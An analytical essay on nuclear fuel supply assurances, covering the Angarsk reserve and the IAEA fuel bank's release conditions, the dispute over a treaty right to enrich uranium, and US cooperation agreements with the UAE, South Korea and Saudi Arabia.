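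The strongest objection to the proposals was that suppliers would keep their own right to enrich uranium. In 2010 twelve countries had civil or military enrichment, and four companies held about 97 percent of the international market. In 2011 UNIDIR reported that no country with the technology had shown any inclination to seriously discuss converting its national plants to multilateral ones. Urenco, Eurodif and the Angarsk centre had owners from several countries, but states that already enriched kept control of all three. ElBaradei's third stage would have answered this objection, but no supplier supported it.

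Gumbi also quoted a commercial version of the argument: if selling nuclear fuel services was profitable, a few countries should not keep the business to themselves, and if it was not, it was hard to see why they were so keen to hold on to it. The suppliers could fairly answer that they might limit enrichment for security reasons whether or not it made money. But that answer would have been more convincing from governments prepared to put their own plants under the same limits.

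Some objectors also had a commercial interest. South Africa and Argentina were considering enrichment, so a restriction might have lost them business. For a country with no such plans, the schemes threatened an option it was unlikely to use. The objectors wanted recipients to meet the obligations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no additional ones. Gumbi complained that most proposals failed to require membership of the treaty or comprehensive safeguards, which might have let countries outside the treaty benefit.

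### The sponsors' reply

The sponsors answered that their schemes were voluntary additions to a market that already worked. The IAEA's May 2009 proposal for a fuel bank, like Russia's for a reserve, would have let recipients keep the right to develop their own fuel cycles. This was a good answer to the claim that the reserves themselves required states to give up that right, but it did not address the expectation that ElBaradei hoped the reserves would create.

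The sponsors also weakened their offer by praising the market's reliability. If supply was already reliable, buyers gained little from a backup and had more reason to wonder what it was for. UNIDIR's 2010 study called political disruptions "quite rare" and described only two: an American postponement of deliveries after India's 1974 test, and the dispute between Iran and Eurodif. It left out the later cutoff of fuel for Tarapur, the American halt in exports to Euratom in 1978 and the refusal of fuel for Brazil's Angra 1. Recipients who remembered those cases had reason to doubt the sponsors' account of the risk.

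The Group of 77 also had practical complaints. One was that the plans before the Board did not provide for finished fuel assemblies or natural uranium. The group suspected, broadly correctly, that the sponsors concentrated on enrichment because they wanted to discourage it. It also pointed out that a government that cut off supply could call the matter a commercial or technical dispute, so that the backup would never start, and could then try to block help inside the IAEA.

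Bruno Pellaud, who had chaired the 2005 expert group, shared this last worry. He expected an influential Board member that had denied fuel to do all it could to stop the IAEA from supplying a replacement. He proposed that the Board write the rules in advance and that the agency's staff apply them without further interference.

### What the objection changed

By March 2011 the Board had approved the two reserves and the British supply assurance. Neither reserve requires a state to renounce enrichment or to have an Additional Protocol, and neither draws on the IAEA's regular budget. These terms match the objectors' main demands, but the objectors had won most of them before they blocked the drafts in June 2009. Those drafts already did not require states to renounce enrichment, Russia had offered to pay for its own reserve, and donors had pledged the money for the IAEA's. The earlier protests,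 from 2004 onwards, probably influenced the terms more than the blocked vote did.

The objectors did not get everything they wanted. The Group of 77 had wanted any decision to be made by consensus in the IAEA's General Conference, where every member has a seat. Instead, the Board approved the British proposal by a vote.

The sponsors gave up more, because several had wanted to exchange secure fuel for a promise not to enrich, and the reserves provide fuel without requiring one. UNIDIR concluded in 2011 that reserves and supplier guarantees could not reduce the risk from new enrichment plants. A supplier that still wanted such a promise had to negotiate it country by country, as the United States did with the United Arab Emirates in January 2009.

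## Setting the release conditions of a fuel reserve, as at Angarsk and the IAEA bank in Kazakhstan

Russia keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, and the IAEA owns another in Kazakhstan. A state whose supply has stopped can ask the IAEA's Director General for uranium from either. To receive any, it must meet the release conditions, which would have excluded most of the states whose supply problems first made fuel assurances an issue.

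### Two stocks and two other schemes

| | Angarsk reserve | IAEA bank |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Storage site of the Angarsk enrichment centre | Ulba Metallurgical Plant, Oskemen |
| Owner | Russia, until delivery | IAEA |
| Stock | 120 tonnes of UF6 | 90 tonnes of UF6 |
| Enrichment | 2 to 4.95 percent, at least a third of it at 4.95 | 4.95 percent |
| Paid for by | Russia | Donors, $150 million |
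| Board approval | 27 November 2009 | 3 December 2010 |
| Filled | Late November 2010 | 10 December 2019 |

Almost all the cost of the Angarsk reserve is the uranium, which the IAEA valued at roughly $250 million. According to UNIDIR, the storage building cost about $1 million, and upkeep costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The IAEA Board approved the reserve by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions.

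The IAEA bank depended on donations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, gave $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. JAEA, Japan's atomic research agency, lists $49 million from the United States, €24.4 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, $5 million from Norway, and $400,000 plus the site from Kazakhstan. The French company Orano filled 32 of the bank's 60 cylinders. Kazatomprom filled the other 28 with Kazakh uranium enriched at a Russian plant (IAEA, 2019).

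Neither reserve is certain to last as long as a new reactor. Donations should cover the costs of the IAEA bank in Kazakhstan until 2036, according to Jawerth's IAEA article *Fully Stocked and Operational*. Either Russia or the IAEA can end the Angarsk agreement with one year's notice.

The British guarantee, which the Board approved in March 2011, involves no stock of uranium. Under the model text in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), a supplier government, a recipient government and the IAEA sign an agreement that accompanies an ordinary enrichment contract. The supplier government promises, "so far as it is able", not to interrupt deliveries, but it may revoke the export licence if its international obligations or its "published export licensing standards" require it to.

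The licensing standards include domestic legislation, and the agreement does not fix them at the date of signature. A new law like the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 would therefore be a valid reason to stop supplying fuel. The supplier's promise lasts three years at most, while the recipient's promises on use, re-export and reprocessing continue after the agreement expires. If the supplier revokes the licence on a permitted ground, it can also ask for the uranium back. A buyer negotiating such a guarantee should ask for the licensing standards in force on the day it signs, and for a term as long as its enrichment contract.

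The United States has its own reserve, the American Assured Fuel Supply, made by diluting highly enriched uranium. The country had diluted 17.4 tonnes of this uranium while the IAEA was still debating its bank, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Will the nuclear fuel bank open for business?* The American government controls the reserve, so it is little help to a buyer that fears an American cutoff.

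### A request, step by step

1. The state tells the Director General that its supply has stopped and explains why. For Angarsk, the cause must be neither technical nor commercial. UNIDIR reports that the claim stands if there is "prima facie evidence" for it and "no clear information to the contrary". For the bank, the IAEA requires that supply to a power plant be "disrupted due to exceptional circumstances impacting availability and/or transfer". The state must also be unable to get LEU on the market, from another government "or by any other such means".

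2. The state must have comprehensive safeguards. Angarsk makes an exception for nuclear-weapon states, which need safeguards only on the uranium they receive.

3. The IAEA's latest annual safeguards report must have concluded that there was "no diversion of declared nuclear material" in the state.

4. The Board of Governors must have no safeguards issue concerning the state under consideration.

5. The state signs a supply agreement. It promises to use the uranium only for power reactors, and not to enrich it further, re-export it or reprocess it without the IAEA's consent.

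6. The Director General decides. The Board receives reports but does not vote.

7. The state pays. Angarsk charges a recent average of the spot price, due on the day of delivery. The bank charges the full cost of replacing the uranium, and the state pays before shipment. At mid-2026 prices, a year's LEU for one 1,000-megawatt reactor would cost about $68 million, before conversion.

8. The uranium leaves. Russia delivers its LEU to the port of St Petersburg, where the IAEA takes ownership and can pass it to the buyer at once. The bank's LEU leaves the Ulba plant by train.

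9. The buyer finds a company to turn the UF6 into fuel assemblies.

The supply agreement gives the right of prior consent to the IAEA, not to a supplier government. This makes the uranium close to free of "national flags", which the 2005 expert group thought buyers would want.

### Where a release can still fail

The IAEA bank accepts a wider range of causes for a supply disruption than the Angarsk reserve does, but it requires the buyer to have run out of alternatives. The Angarsk conditions do not require this, though Harvey, in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*, notes that the Board called the reserve "a back-up solution only".

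Under either definition, the Director General could find it hard to decide whether a disruption qualifies. When Russia held back fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor in 2007, it blamed late payments, but Iran denied paying late. An unpaid invoice might count as "clear information to the contrary", even if the supplier's real motive was political. A long licensing delay is also hard to classify, because the supplier has not refused. A drafter could settle both cases by treating any delay beyond, say, six months as a disruption, unless an arbitrator finds that the buyer owes money.

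The safeguards condition in step 4 gives the Board an indirect way to block a release. The IAEA largely followed Bruno Pellaud's advice to keep the Board out of individual decisions, but a state loses its eligibility while a safeguards issue is under consideration, before the Board has found a breach. Harvey expects the 35-member Board to reject a false accusation by majority vote. It might, but a supplier with enough allies could keep the issue open for months while the buyer's fuel ran down. The condition would be safer for buyers if it counted only breaches that the Board had formally found, or issues that were already open when supply stopped.

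At Angarsk, Russia can also stop a release by withholding the export licence. Russia issues any export authorisation under its own law, according to an American diplomatic cable of November 2009, published as Scoop's *Cablegate*. The agreement obliges Russia to arrange the licences "timeously" but sets no deadline, and the only remedy for a dispute is consultation. Russia could have removed much of this risk by issuing a standing licence in advance for the whole 120 tonnes. The IAEA owns the fuel in Kazakhstan, so it does not have this problem there, but it still relies on the host to let the trains leave.

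Neither reserve covers fabrication. If the company that normally makes a reactor's fuel assemblies is in the country that stopped supply, the buyer could own the uranium but be unable to use it. The British text mentions fabrication only as something a later agreement might cover. Harvey thought including fabrication could also ease the suspicion that supply assurances are a way of discouraging enrichment. An IAEA contract reserving a place in the queue at two or three fabricators would probably help a small buyer more than another 90 tonnes of UF6.

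The enrichment level can also be a problem, because a reload often needs uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, and two thirds of the Angarsk stock may be enriched to as little as 2 percent. The buyer is not allowed to enrich the uranium further unless the IAEA agrees, although it can mix uranium of lower and higher enrichment.

### Storage in Russia and transit since 2022

The Angarsk reserve was always poor protection against a cutoff by Russia. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it has become harder to recommend even to buyers who fear a cutoff by another supplier. The uranium has to cross Russia to St Petersburg, and the buyer needs a ship, an insurer and a bank willing to handle a Russian nuclear export. Ukraine has put sanctions on the enrichment centre that stores the stock.

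Kazakhstan has no coast on the open sea, so uranium from the IAEA bank also has to cross other countries. Orano's cylinders took more than four weeks to travel by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and then by train. The IAEA intended to use the same route for deliveries. It has a transit agreement with Russia, and the entry in FAO's database of laws, *Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, lists Rosatom as the responsible body. The IAEA also signed a transport contract with Rosatom's trading company Tenex in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*.

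The IAEA has a second transit agreement, with China, so Russia alone cannot block the uranium's export. A third route runs across the Caspian Sea. Mining Weekly's *Kazatomprom says geopolitical tensions yet to disrupt uranium exports* (2026) reports the company's statement in March 2026 that its exports were moving without restriction both through Russia and along the Caspian route. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because Kazatomprom was describing commercial uranium. To send enriched UF6 across the Caspian, the IAEA would need permission from each country on the way. It would be better to get that permission now than after a request for fuel arrives.

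### How long 90 tonnes would last

Uranium makes up 67.6 percent of the weight of UF6, so 90 tonnes of UF6 contain about 61 tonnes of uranium. A 1,000-megawatt reactor uses about 20 tonnes of LEU a year:

61 / 20 ≈ 3 years for one reactor

61 / (5 × 20) ≈ 0.6 years, or 7 months, for five

The first result agrees with Jawerth, who puts the stock at one full core or three reloads. The IAEA describes the 90 tonnes as UF6, but JAEA describes them as uranium. JAEA's figure fits the number of cylinders better, because thirteen standard cylinders hold about 20 tonnes of uranium, so sixty full ones would hold about 92.

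| Stock | Uranium | One reactor | Five reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, if 90 tonnes of UF6 | 61 tonnes | 3 years | 7 months |
| IAEA bank, if 90 tonnes of uranium | 90 tonnes | 4½ years | 11 months |
| Angarsk, whole stock | 81 tonnes | 4 years | 10 months |
| Angarsk, least available at 4.5 percent | 32 tonnes | 19 months | 4 months |

The last row assumes that Russia stored only the required 40 tonnes of UF6 at 4.95 percent and everything else at 2 percent. Mixing the 40 tonnes with about 7 tonnes of the 2 percent material gives 47 tonnes at 4.5 percent. The actual stock may well have a better mix of enrichment levels.

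The bank could supply a state that has one reactor with enriched uranium through a three-year cutoff, which is a serious benefit. A state with five reactors would mostly gain time to find another seller. The published conditions also contain no rule for dividing the stock if two states ask at once, as they might if a large supplier stopped exporting.

### Five past cases

Neither reserve existed when most of these disputes happened, but the conditions are clear enough to apply to them.

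| Case | Need for fuel | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1980 | American law blocked fuel for Tarapur | Several plants closed to inspectors | Shut out |
| Brazil, 1981 | The United States withheld fuel for Angra 1 | Not comprehensive until 1994 | Shut out |
| Iran, 1991 | No working power reactor | Comprehensive agreement in force | No qualifying need |
| Iran, 2009 | Research reactor fuel at nearly 20 percent | Issue before the Board | Shut out |
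| Ukraine, 2022 | Gave up Russian fuel and found other sellers | Comprehensive agreement in force | Probably eligible, but without a qualifying need |

India and Brazil would not have qualified for fuel from a reserve that requires comprehensive safeguards. Neither accepted them, which is also why both lost their American fuel. Argentina and South Africa would not have qualified at the time either. Such a reserve cannot help a state that loses its supply because it refuses comprehensive safeguards, however reliable the reserve is otherwise.

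India would also have risked putting itself in breach of the 1963 agreement by drawing on a reserve, because its promise to run Tarapur only on American uranium still stood in 1980. A state that signs an exclusive supply contract should therefore insist on an exception for uranium from the IAEA.

Iran would not have qualified for fuel from the reserves in either case, for different reasons. In 1991 it had no power plant whose fuel supply could stop, though the safeguards conditions would not have been an obstacle. In 2009 they were an obstacle, because the Board had an unresolved case on Iran. Harvey wrote the following year that Iran's safeguards violations made it ineligible for Angarsk. Even a clean record would not have helped, because the reserves hold uranium enriched to below 5 percent, for power reactors.

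Ukraine is the only one of the five that comes close to qualifying. It could not have relied on Angarsk, because Russia controls that reserve. It could have asked the IAEA bank if Western suppliers had been unable to replace Russian enrichment, but with 15 reactors before the war, it would have used up the whole stock in two to four months. Step 4 might also have been an obstacle. In March 2022 the Board took up the safety, security and safeguards implications of the war in Ukraine. On a literal reading, that was a safeguards issue under consideration, and Russia, which sits on the Board, could have argued that it made Ukraine ineligible. The Director General would probably have rejected the argument, but the condition should rule it out, since a state should not lose access because another country's army has occupied its power station.

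The release conditions suit states in good standing whose suppliers all refuse to sell to them for reasons unrelated to safeguards. None of the five cases fits this description. West Germany and its Euratom partners came closer in 1978, but they had stocks and could buy from other sellers. Taiwan, which demanded forty years of guaranteed enrichment in 1980, could not have applied because it is not a member of the IAEA.

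The safeguards conditions were not necessarily a mistake, because without them a state could build unsafeguarded plants, lose its commercial supply as a result and get replacement fuel from the IAEA. Many of the developing countries that resisted the reserves also wanted comprehensive safeguards as a condition. But with them, the sponsors could not expect the reserves to reassure the states that had worried the sponsors most.

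### Why nobody has drawn on the reserves

No state is reported to have taken uranium from either reserve by late 2026. The Ulba plant said that nobody had requested LEU from the bank since it opened in 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. That statement does not cover Angarsk. The Director General must tell the Board about any request to the bank, so 35 governments would know of it, and even a refusal would probably become public.

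We can infer little from the reserves' lack of use alone, because political cutoffs are rare. Even if each of the roughly seventeen states that depend on imported enrichment faced a 0.6 percent yearly risk of a forced shutdown, the upper limit calculated earlier, we would expect only one or two shutdowns among them in the sixteen years since Russia filled the Angarsk reserve. The chance of none would be about one in five.

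There are four common explanations, and each would leave different evidence:

- The reserves deter cutoffs, because a supplier gains less from stopping fuel that the buyer can replace. Papers showing that a government considered a cutoff and dropped it because of a reserve would support this. So would a fall in threats against eligible states but not against the others.

- The market works. If so, eligible states that lose a supplier should find another without asking the IAEA.

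- The reserves are too small. In that case a state with several reactors might run short and still not think a request worthwhile, while states with one or two reactors would apply.

- The conditions exclude the states that worry. Refused requests would show this directly. States that later became eligible should also start to rely less on their own stocks and plants.

The market explanation has the most support so far. Harvey predicted in 2010 that few or no states might join the Angarsk scheme if they thought the market was reliable enough, and Ukraine found other sellers when it gave up Russian fuel. But Ukraine is a single case, and it had strong political backing from its new suppliers' governments. A buyer without that backing might have done worse.

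The reserves may have deterred suppliers from cutting off fuel. But suppliers had not forced any eligible state to shut down a power plant in the decades before the reserves opened, so the absence of shutdowns since then is not a change. The reserves' size matters for countries with large fleets, but it cannot explain why countries with a single reactor have been silent, since the bank holds enough fuel to run one reactor for at least three years.

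Exclusion explains why the reserves would not have helped India or Iran, but not why eligible states have made no requests. Brazil is a partial test of whether the reserves reassure states that could use them. It has had comprehensive safeguards since 1994, so it is no longer excluded for lacking them, yet it kept adding centrifuges at Resende after both reserves had opened. Either Brazil did not find the reserves reassuring enough, or it was enriching mainly for other reasons, such as its submarine programme. A better test would be whether a state with a small civilian programme and no military interest in enrichment cut its fuel stocks or dropped a planned enrichment plant, and gave the IAEA bank as its reason.

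## Asking a state to give up enrichment, and the dispute over the right to enrich

Neither fuel reserve requires its users to give up enrichment, so a supplier state that wants such a promise has to negotiate it with each country. The United States has sought these promises through its 123 agreements, the cooperation agreements that American law requires before major nuclear exports. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) made a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at home, which American officials later called the "gold standard". Several other governments refused to follow its example. In July 2026 the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that could lead to an enrichment plant there.

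Governments that refuse often argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives them a right to enrich, which other governments dispute.

### What Article IV protects

Under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties "to develop research, production and use of nuclear ...". In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article IV does not mention enrichment or any other particular technology.

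On the broad reading, peaceful enrichment is part of producing nuclear energy, so a state may do it if it is not seeking weapons and accepts inspection. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, takes this view. Article III gives the view some support because it allows states without nuclear weapons to import, under safeguards, equipment for producing "special fissionable material", which includes enriched uranium. But the term also covers plutonium, which every uranium-fuelled reactor produces, so the drafters may have had reactors in mind.

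On the narrow reading, the treaty protects only activities where inspectors could detect diversion to weapons early enough to prevent it. Article III describes the purpose of safeguards as preventing such diversion, which a late warning cannot do. Inspectors might get only a few days' warning at an enrichment plant with a stock of reactor-grade fuel. Supporters of this reading also point out that the treaty bans nuclear explosives even for digging canals, because nobody could tell them from weapons. They conclude that a peaceful purpose is not always enough to protect an activity.

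Each side can cite the negotiations. William Foster, who headed the American arms control agency, told the Senate in July 1968 that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II if it was under safeguards. Spain had wanted the treaty to cover the whole technology of reactors and fuels, but the final text did not include this. The omission suggests that no government has to sell centrifuges, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a state may build its own.

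Both sides can also cite the treaty's review conferences. In 1995 and 2000 the parties added Article III to the list of articles that peaceful use must conform to, which ties the right more closely to safeguards. In 2000 and 2010 they agreed to respect each country's "fuel cycle policies", which seems to include a decision to enrich.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided the question of whether states have a right to enrich. The Security Council had since 2006 required Iran to suspend enrichment, so the Council could override whatever right Iran had. An interim agreement in 2013 provided for a future "mutually defined" enrichment programme. Iran's president announced that the world had recognised Iran's right to enrich, and Secretary of State John Kerry denied it. The final deal let Iran enrich to 3.67 percent for fifteen years, but referred only to a right to peaceful nuclear energy.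 Its parties added that it set no precedent for other states or for the meaning of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The broad reading is probably better, mainly because of how the parties have behaved. West Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all enriched uranium as parties without nuclear weapons, and other governments did not treat this as a breach. The narrow reading's point about timing is still a good reason not to sell the technology.

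Whether states have a legal right to enrich matters less when drafting an agreement than the dispute over it suggests. A state can promise not to use a right it has, and Article IV does not oblige any government to sell reactors to a state that refuses to make that promise. The right matters in the bargaining, because a government that believes it is giving up something valuable will expect something valuable in return.

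### The promise the UAE made

The UAE announced in 2008, before it had an agreement with the United States, that it would not enrich or reprocess. Article 7 of the 2009 agreement made this binding by stating that the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory". The UAE also accepted the Additional Protocol, and the United States may end cooperation if the UAE breaks its promise.

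The UAE gave up fairly little by making the promise. It had no enrichment programme to close, and it needed American cooperation to get the four reactors it bought from South Korea, because their design included American technology. It also did not depend on one government for fuel. In 2012 it announced contracts worth about $3 billion with six companies, including Urenco, France's Areva and Russia's Tenex.

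An agreed minute attached to the agreement requires the UAE's terms to be "no less favorable" than those the United States gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If one of those states gets better terms, the UAE can ask for details and for talks on amending the agreement.

The minute obliges the United States only to consult, which is weaker than giving the UAE a right to leave. Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), however, warns that the UAE "could opt out" of its commitments because of the Saudi agreement. The UAE could still argue, with some justice, that it had agreed to permanent restrictions on the understanding that its neighbours would face them too.

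Taiwan accepted a similar ban in an agreement that took effect in 2014. It had given up weapons research under American pressure in the 1970s and 1980s, and it relied on the United States for its defence. Few other buyers would find it as hard to refuse, so Taiwan's consent is weak evidence that the gold standard could become a general rule.

### Vietnam, Jordan and South Korea

Vietnam would only state an intention, which it could abandon without breaking its 2014 agreement. In the agreement's preamble, it said it intended to buy fuel services on the international market instead of acquiring sensitive technology.

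Jordan, which has uranium deposits, refused to give up enrichment even though it wanted American reactors. Its officials objected to restrictions that went beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty and applied only to one country or region. The talks stalled, and in 2013 Jordan chose Russia, which was willing to sell without such a commitment, to build two reactors. Jordan dropped the project in 2018 over financing.

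By then the Obama administration had told Congress that it would decide case by case whether to ask a state to give up enrichment. The hardest case was South Korea, an ally with a large reactor fleet and an export industry. It had promised in a 1992 declaration with North Korea not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants, but North Korea had broken that declaration. American officials also remembered that South Korean scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without telling the IAEA.

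South Korea and the United States had to extend their old agreement by two years to settle the matter. The new agreement, in force since November 2015, neither bans enrichment nor permits it outright. South Korea may enrich American-supplied uranium to less than 20 percent if both governments agree in writing after consultations in a high-level commission. This meant South Korea did not have to renounce enrichment, and the United States did not have to decide whether to allow it. The United States kept opposing South Korean enrichment for another ten years.

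### The suppliers' rules of 2011

A buyer that could not get enrichment technology from the United States might try another exporter. In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, tightened its guidelines to make this harder. Until then, they had asked members only to show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Now a recipient should meet a list of conditions, including these:

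- It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and complies with it.

- The IAEA has not found it in serious breach of its safeguards agreement.

- It has comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force or, until it does, other suitable safeguards arranged with the IAEA, such as a regional inspection system.

- It controls its own nuclear exports effectively.

- It promises the supplier peaceful use, permanent safeguards and adequate physical protection.

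The mention of a regional system accommodated Argentina and Brazil, which had refused the Additional Protocol but inspect each other through ABACC. Suppliers should also sell enrichment plants in a form the buyer cannot copy, often called a "black box".

The rules do not ask any state to renounce enrichment, and they do not apply to a plant that a state develops by itself. They are not legally binding. They mainly stop suppliers from competing for reactor orders by offering enrichment technology, the practice that had worried American officials about West Germany's sale to Brazil.

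### Saudi Arabia's agreement of 2026

Saudi Arabia has wanted its own enrichment for years. In 2019 its energy minister said, "We want to go for the full cycle", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. A year earlier, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would do the same as soon as possible. Talks with the United States lasted more than a decade, largely because Saudi Arabia rejected both the gold standard and the Additional Protocol. The United States eventually dropped both demands.

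The American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal* reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended the deal by saying that "these agreements uphold the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". But the text leaves enrichment open. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), uranium "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a two-year joint study. It says a plant using American technology could enrich to 5 percent, or up to 20 percent after a further study.

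The United States can still refuse consent when the study ends, so Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal* overstates the arrangement by describing it as consent given upfront. However, The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study did not support a plant, Saudi Arabia could build its own or find another supplier after ten years. If so, the study would determine who builds a Saudi plant and when, but not whether Saudi Arabia may have one. The terms may be in two side letters that remain confidential.

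The study is supposed to consider commercial feasibility, and the plant should fail that test. Saudi Arabia has sought bids for two 1,400-megawatt reactors, which would need about 384,000 SWU a year. By the cost formula used earlier, enriching that much uranium at home would cost around $350 per SWU, compared with a market price of $200, adding $58 million a year. Exports might justify a larger plant, but Saudi Arabia would have to win customers from established companies. Its own ore would not help much, because the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency have described the known deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine.

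Saudi Arabia accepted a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out, instead of the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could visit covered sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there. But the agreement covers only places where Saudi Arabia and the United States work together. The Additional Protocol's main advantage is that it lets inspectors follow up suspicions elsewhere, which this agreement does not seem to allow.

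The United States could argue that this arrangement counts as "appropriate safeguards" under the suppliers' rules of 2011. The argument is weak because the rules allow a substitute only until an Additional Protocol is in force, and Saudi Arabia has not agreed to one. The American government's own assessment also found that Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive export controls, another of the 2011 conditions. If the United States sold Saudi Arabia a plant anyway, Russia and China could cite that sale the next time Washington objected to one of theirs.

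### Congress and the Saudi agreement

Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, wrote a Senate bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required both the gold standard and the Additional Protocol for Saudi Arabia. It did not pass. In November 2025 the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Jim Risch, and its senior Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen, separately called for a gold standard agreement, according to the Arms Control Association.

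The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. The procedure favours the President, because the agreement takes effect after 90 days of session unless both chambers pass a resolution against it, which the President can veto. In March seven senators had introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4243* (2026), to require a vote of approval instead, but the agreement went forward under the ordinary rule.

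Markey and Merkley introduced a resolution to block the deal in October. On 1 December they expected a Senate vote within days, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026), but the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers. The agreement should take effect later in December, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

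That will not settle the matter for Saudi Arabia. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and the two senators have promised to keep trying to stop or restrict the pact. Congress could make exports depend on an Additional Protocol, as it once set non-proliferation conditions for exports to China. President Donald Trump has also demanded that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, and so recognise Israel, although the agreement does not mention the accords. Like India with Tarapur, Saudi Arabia therefore has a thirty-year agreement whose benefits depend on later decisions in Washington.

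### South Korea since the 2025 summit

In November 2025 the United States changed its position on South Korean enrichment. A joint fact sheet said the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, consistent with the 2015 agreement and subject to American law. The fact sheet gives no date, capacity or enrichment level, and the United States does not plan to supply the technology.

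Formal talks on carrying out the summit agreements opened in Seoul in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). By November, the talks had made little progress on enrichment, and South Korea's nuclear export association had hired a Washington lobbying firm, according to Kim (2026) in the newspaper *Segye Ilbo*. Congress may not need to approve a new agreement if the two governments use the procedure from 2015. Even so, Yu (2026) reported for the Korean news service Newspim that observers expected the Democrats' election victory to make wider enrichment rights harder to obtain.

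The Saudi deal gave South Koreans a new grievance. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued in July that American willingness to allow Saudi enrichment was inconsistent with the treatment of South Korea. The comparison is a little unfair, because both countries now have a similar clause requiring written American consent. But South Korea has the stronger commercial case. Its reactors total about 26,000 megawatts. The same cost formula gives about $180 per SWU for a plant that could supply them all, slightly less than the market price, though it probably understates the cost for a newcomer. South Korea also has an Additional Protocol, and Saudi Arabia does not.

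### Is a strict rule unfair?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. Critics of the gold standard object that it further divides the second group, largely by how much each state needs the United States. The UAE and Taiwan gave up enrichment and reprocessing, while Japan has advance American consent to reprocess. India has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, although it has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. Developing countries made a similar complaint about the fuel reserves.

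The critics also consider the exchange unequal, because the buyer makes a permanent promise while the supplier can stop cooperating after a change of law or government. A strict rule also may not prevent enrichment. If the buyer goes to a less demanding seller, as Jordan did, the United States loses both the sale and its prior consent rights.

Defenders of a strict rule answer that centrifuges can outlast the government that acquired them. The Shah's Iran was an American partner when it invested in Eurodif, and an enrichment plant built for it would have passed to the revolutionary government. A supplier cannot take back what the buyer's engineers have learned. Safeguards would detect misuse, but perhaps too late to stop it.

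Supporters of asking states to give up enrichment can also argue that exceptions create the discrimination, since no buyer would have to accept less than its neighbour if the United States asked the same of every new partner. Saudi Arabia's terms give the UAE grounds to reopen its agreement and Iran another reason to reject limits. Most newcomers would also give up little, because they can buy or stockpile fuel for less than an enrichment plant would cost. On competition from other suppliers, the Arms Control Association points out that neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and that Russia prefers to sell reactors with fuel for life.

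The critics are right that the United States has never applied one rule to all its partners and will not give up its own enrichment. But the defenders have the better argument about consequences, because buyers do compare terms. The UAE wrote a comparison with its neighbours into its agreement, and South Korean newspapers drew one within days of the Saudi deal. A supplier that wants to make exceptions should base them on published conditions that any state could meet, such as the size of its reactor fleet and an Additional Protocol.

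### Four ways to write the clause

| Clause | Example | What the next buyer is likely to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent renunciation | UAE, 2009 | A guarantee that neighbours will get nothing better |
| Time limit | Iran, 2015 | A shorter limit |
| Consent case by case | South Korea, 2015; Saudi Arabia, 2026 | The same study or commission |
| Silence or a statement of intent | Vietnam, 2014 | Silence as well |

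Permanent renunciation is the easiest promise to verify, because a single centrifuge would break it. It suits a state with few reactors, no enrichment programme and several fuel suppliers. The buyer should ask for the promise to lapse if deliveries stop for political reasons, and for a comparison clause stronger than the UAE's. If a neighbour got better terms, those terms could apply automatically to the buyer after six months of failed talks. The supplier would then have to consider the consequences of every later exception before granting it.

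A buyer gives up less by forgoing enrichment for a fixed period than by renouncing it permanently. The period can also match what the supplier provides, for instance by lasting as long as the supply contract, as the IAEA's expert group had suggested. But both sides know when the period ends, so the buyer can train engineers and prepare a site in the meantime, and its bargaining position improves each year. Critics of the 2015 deal with Iran objected to its expiry dates for this reason. American negotiators have since sought a suspension of 15 to 20 years, while Iran has refused to stop enriching. A drafter could make the end of the period depend on conditions as well as a date, such as an Additional Protocol in force and enough reactors to use the plant's output.

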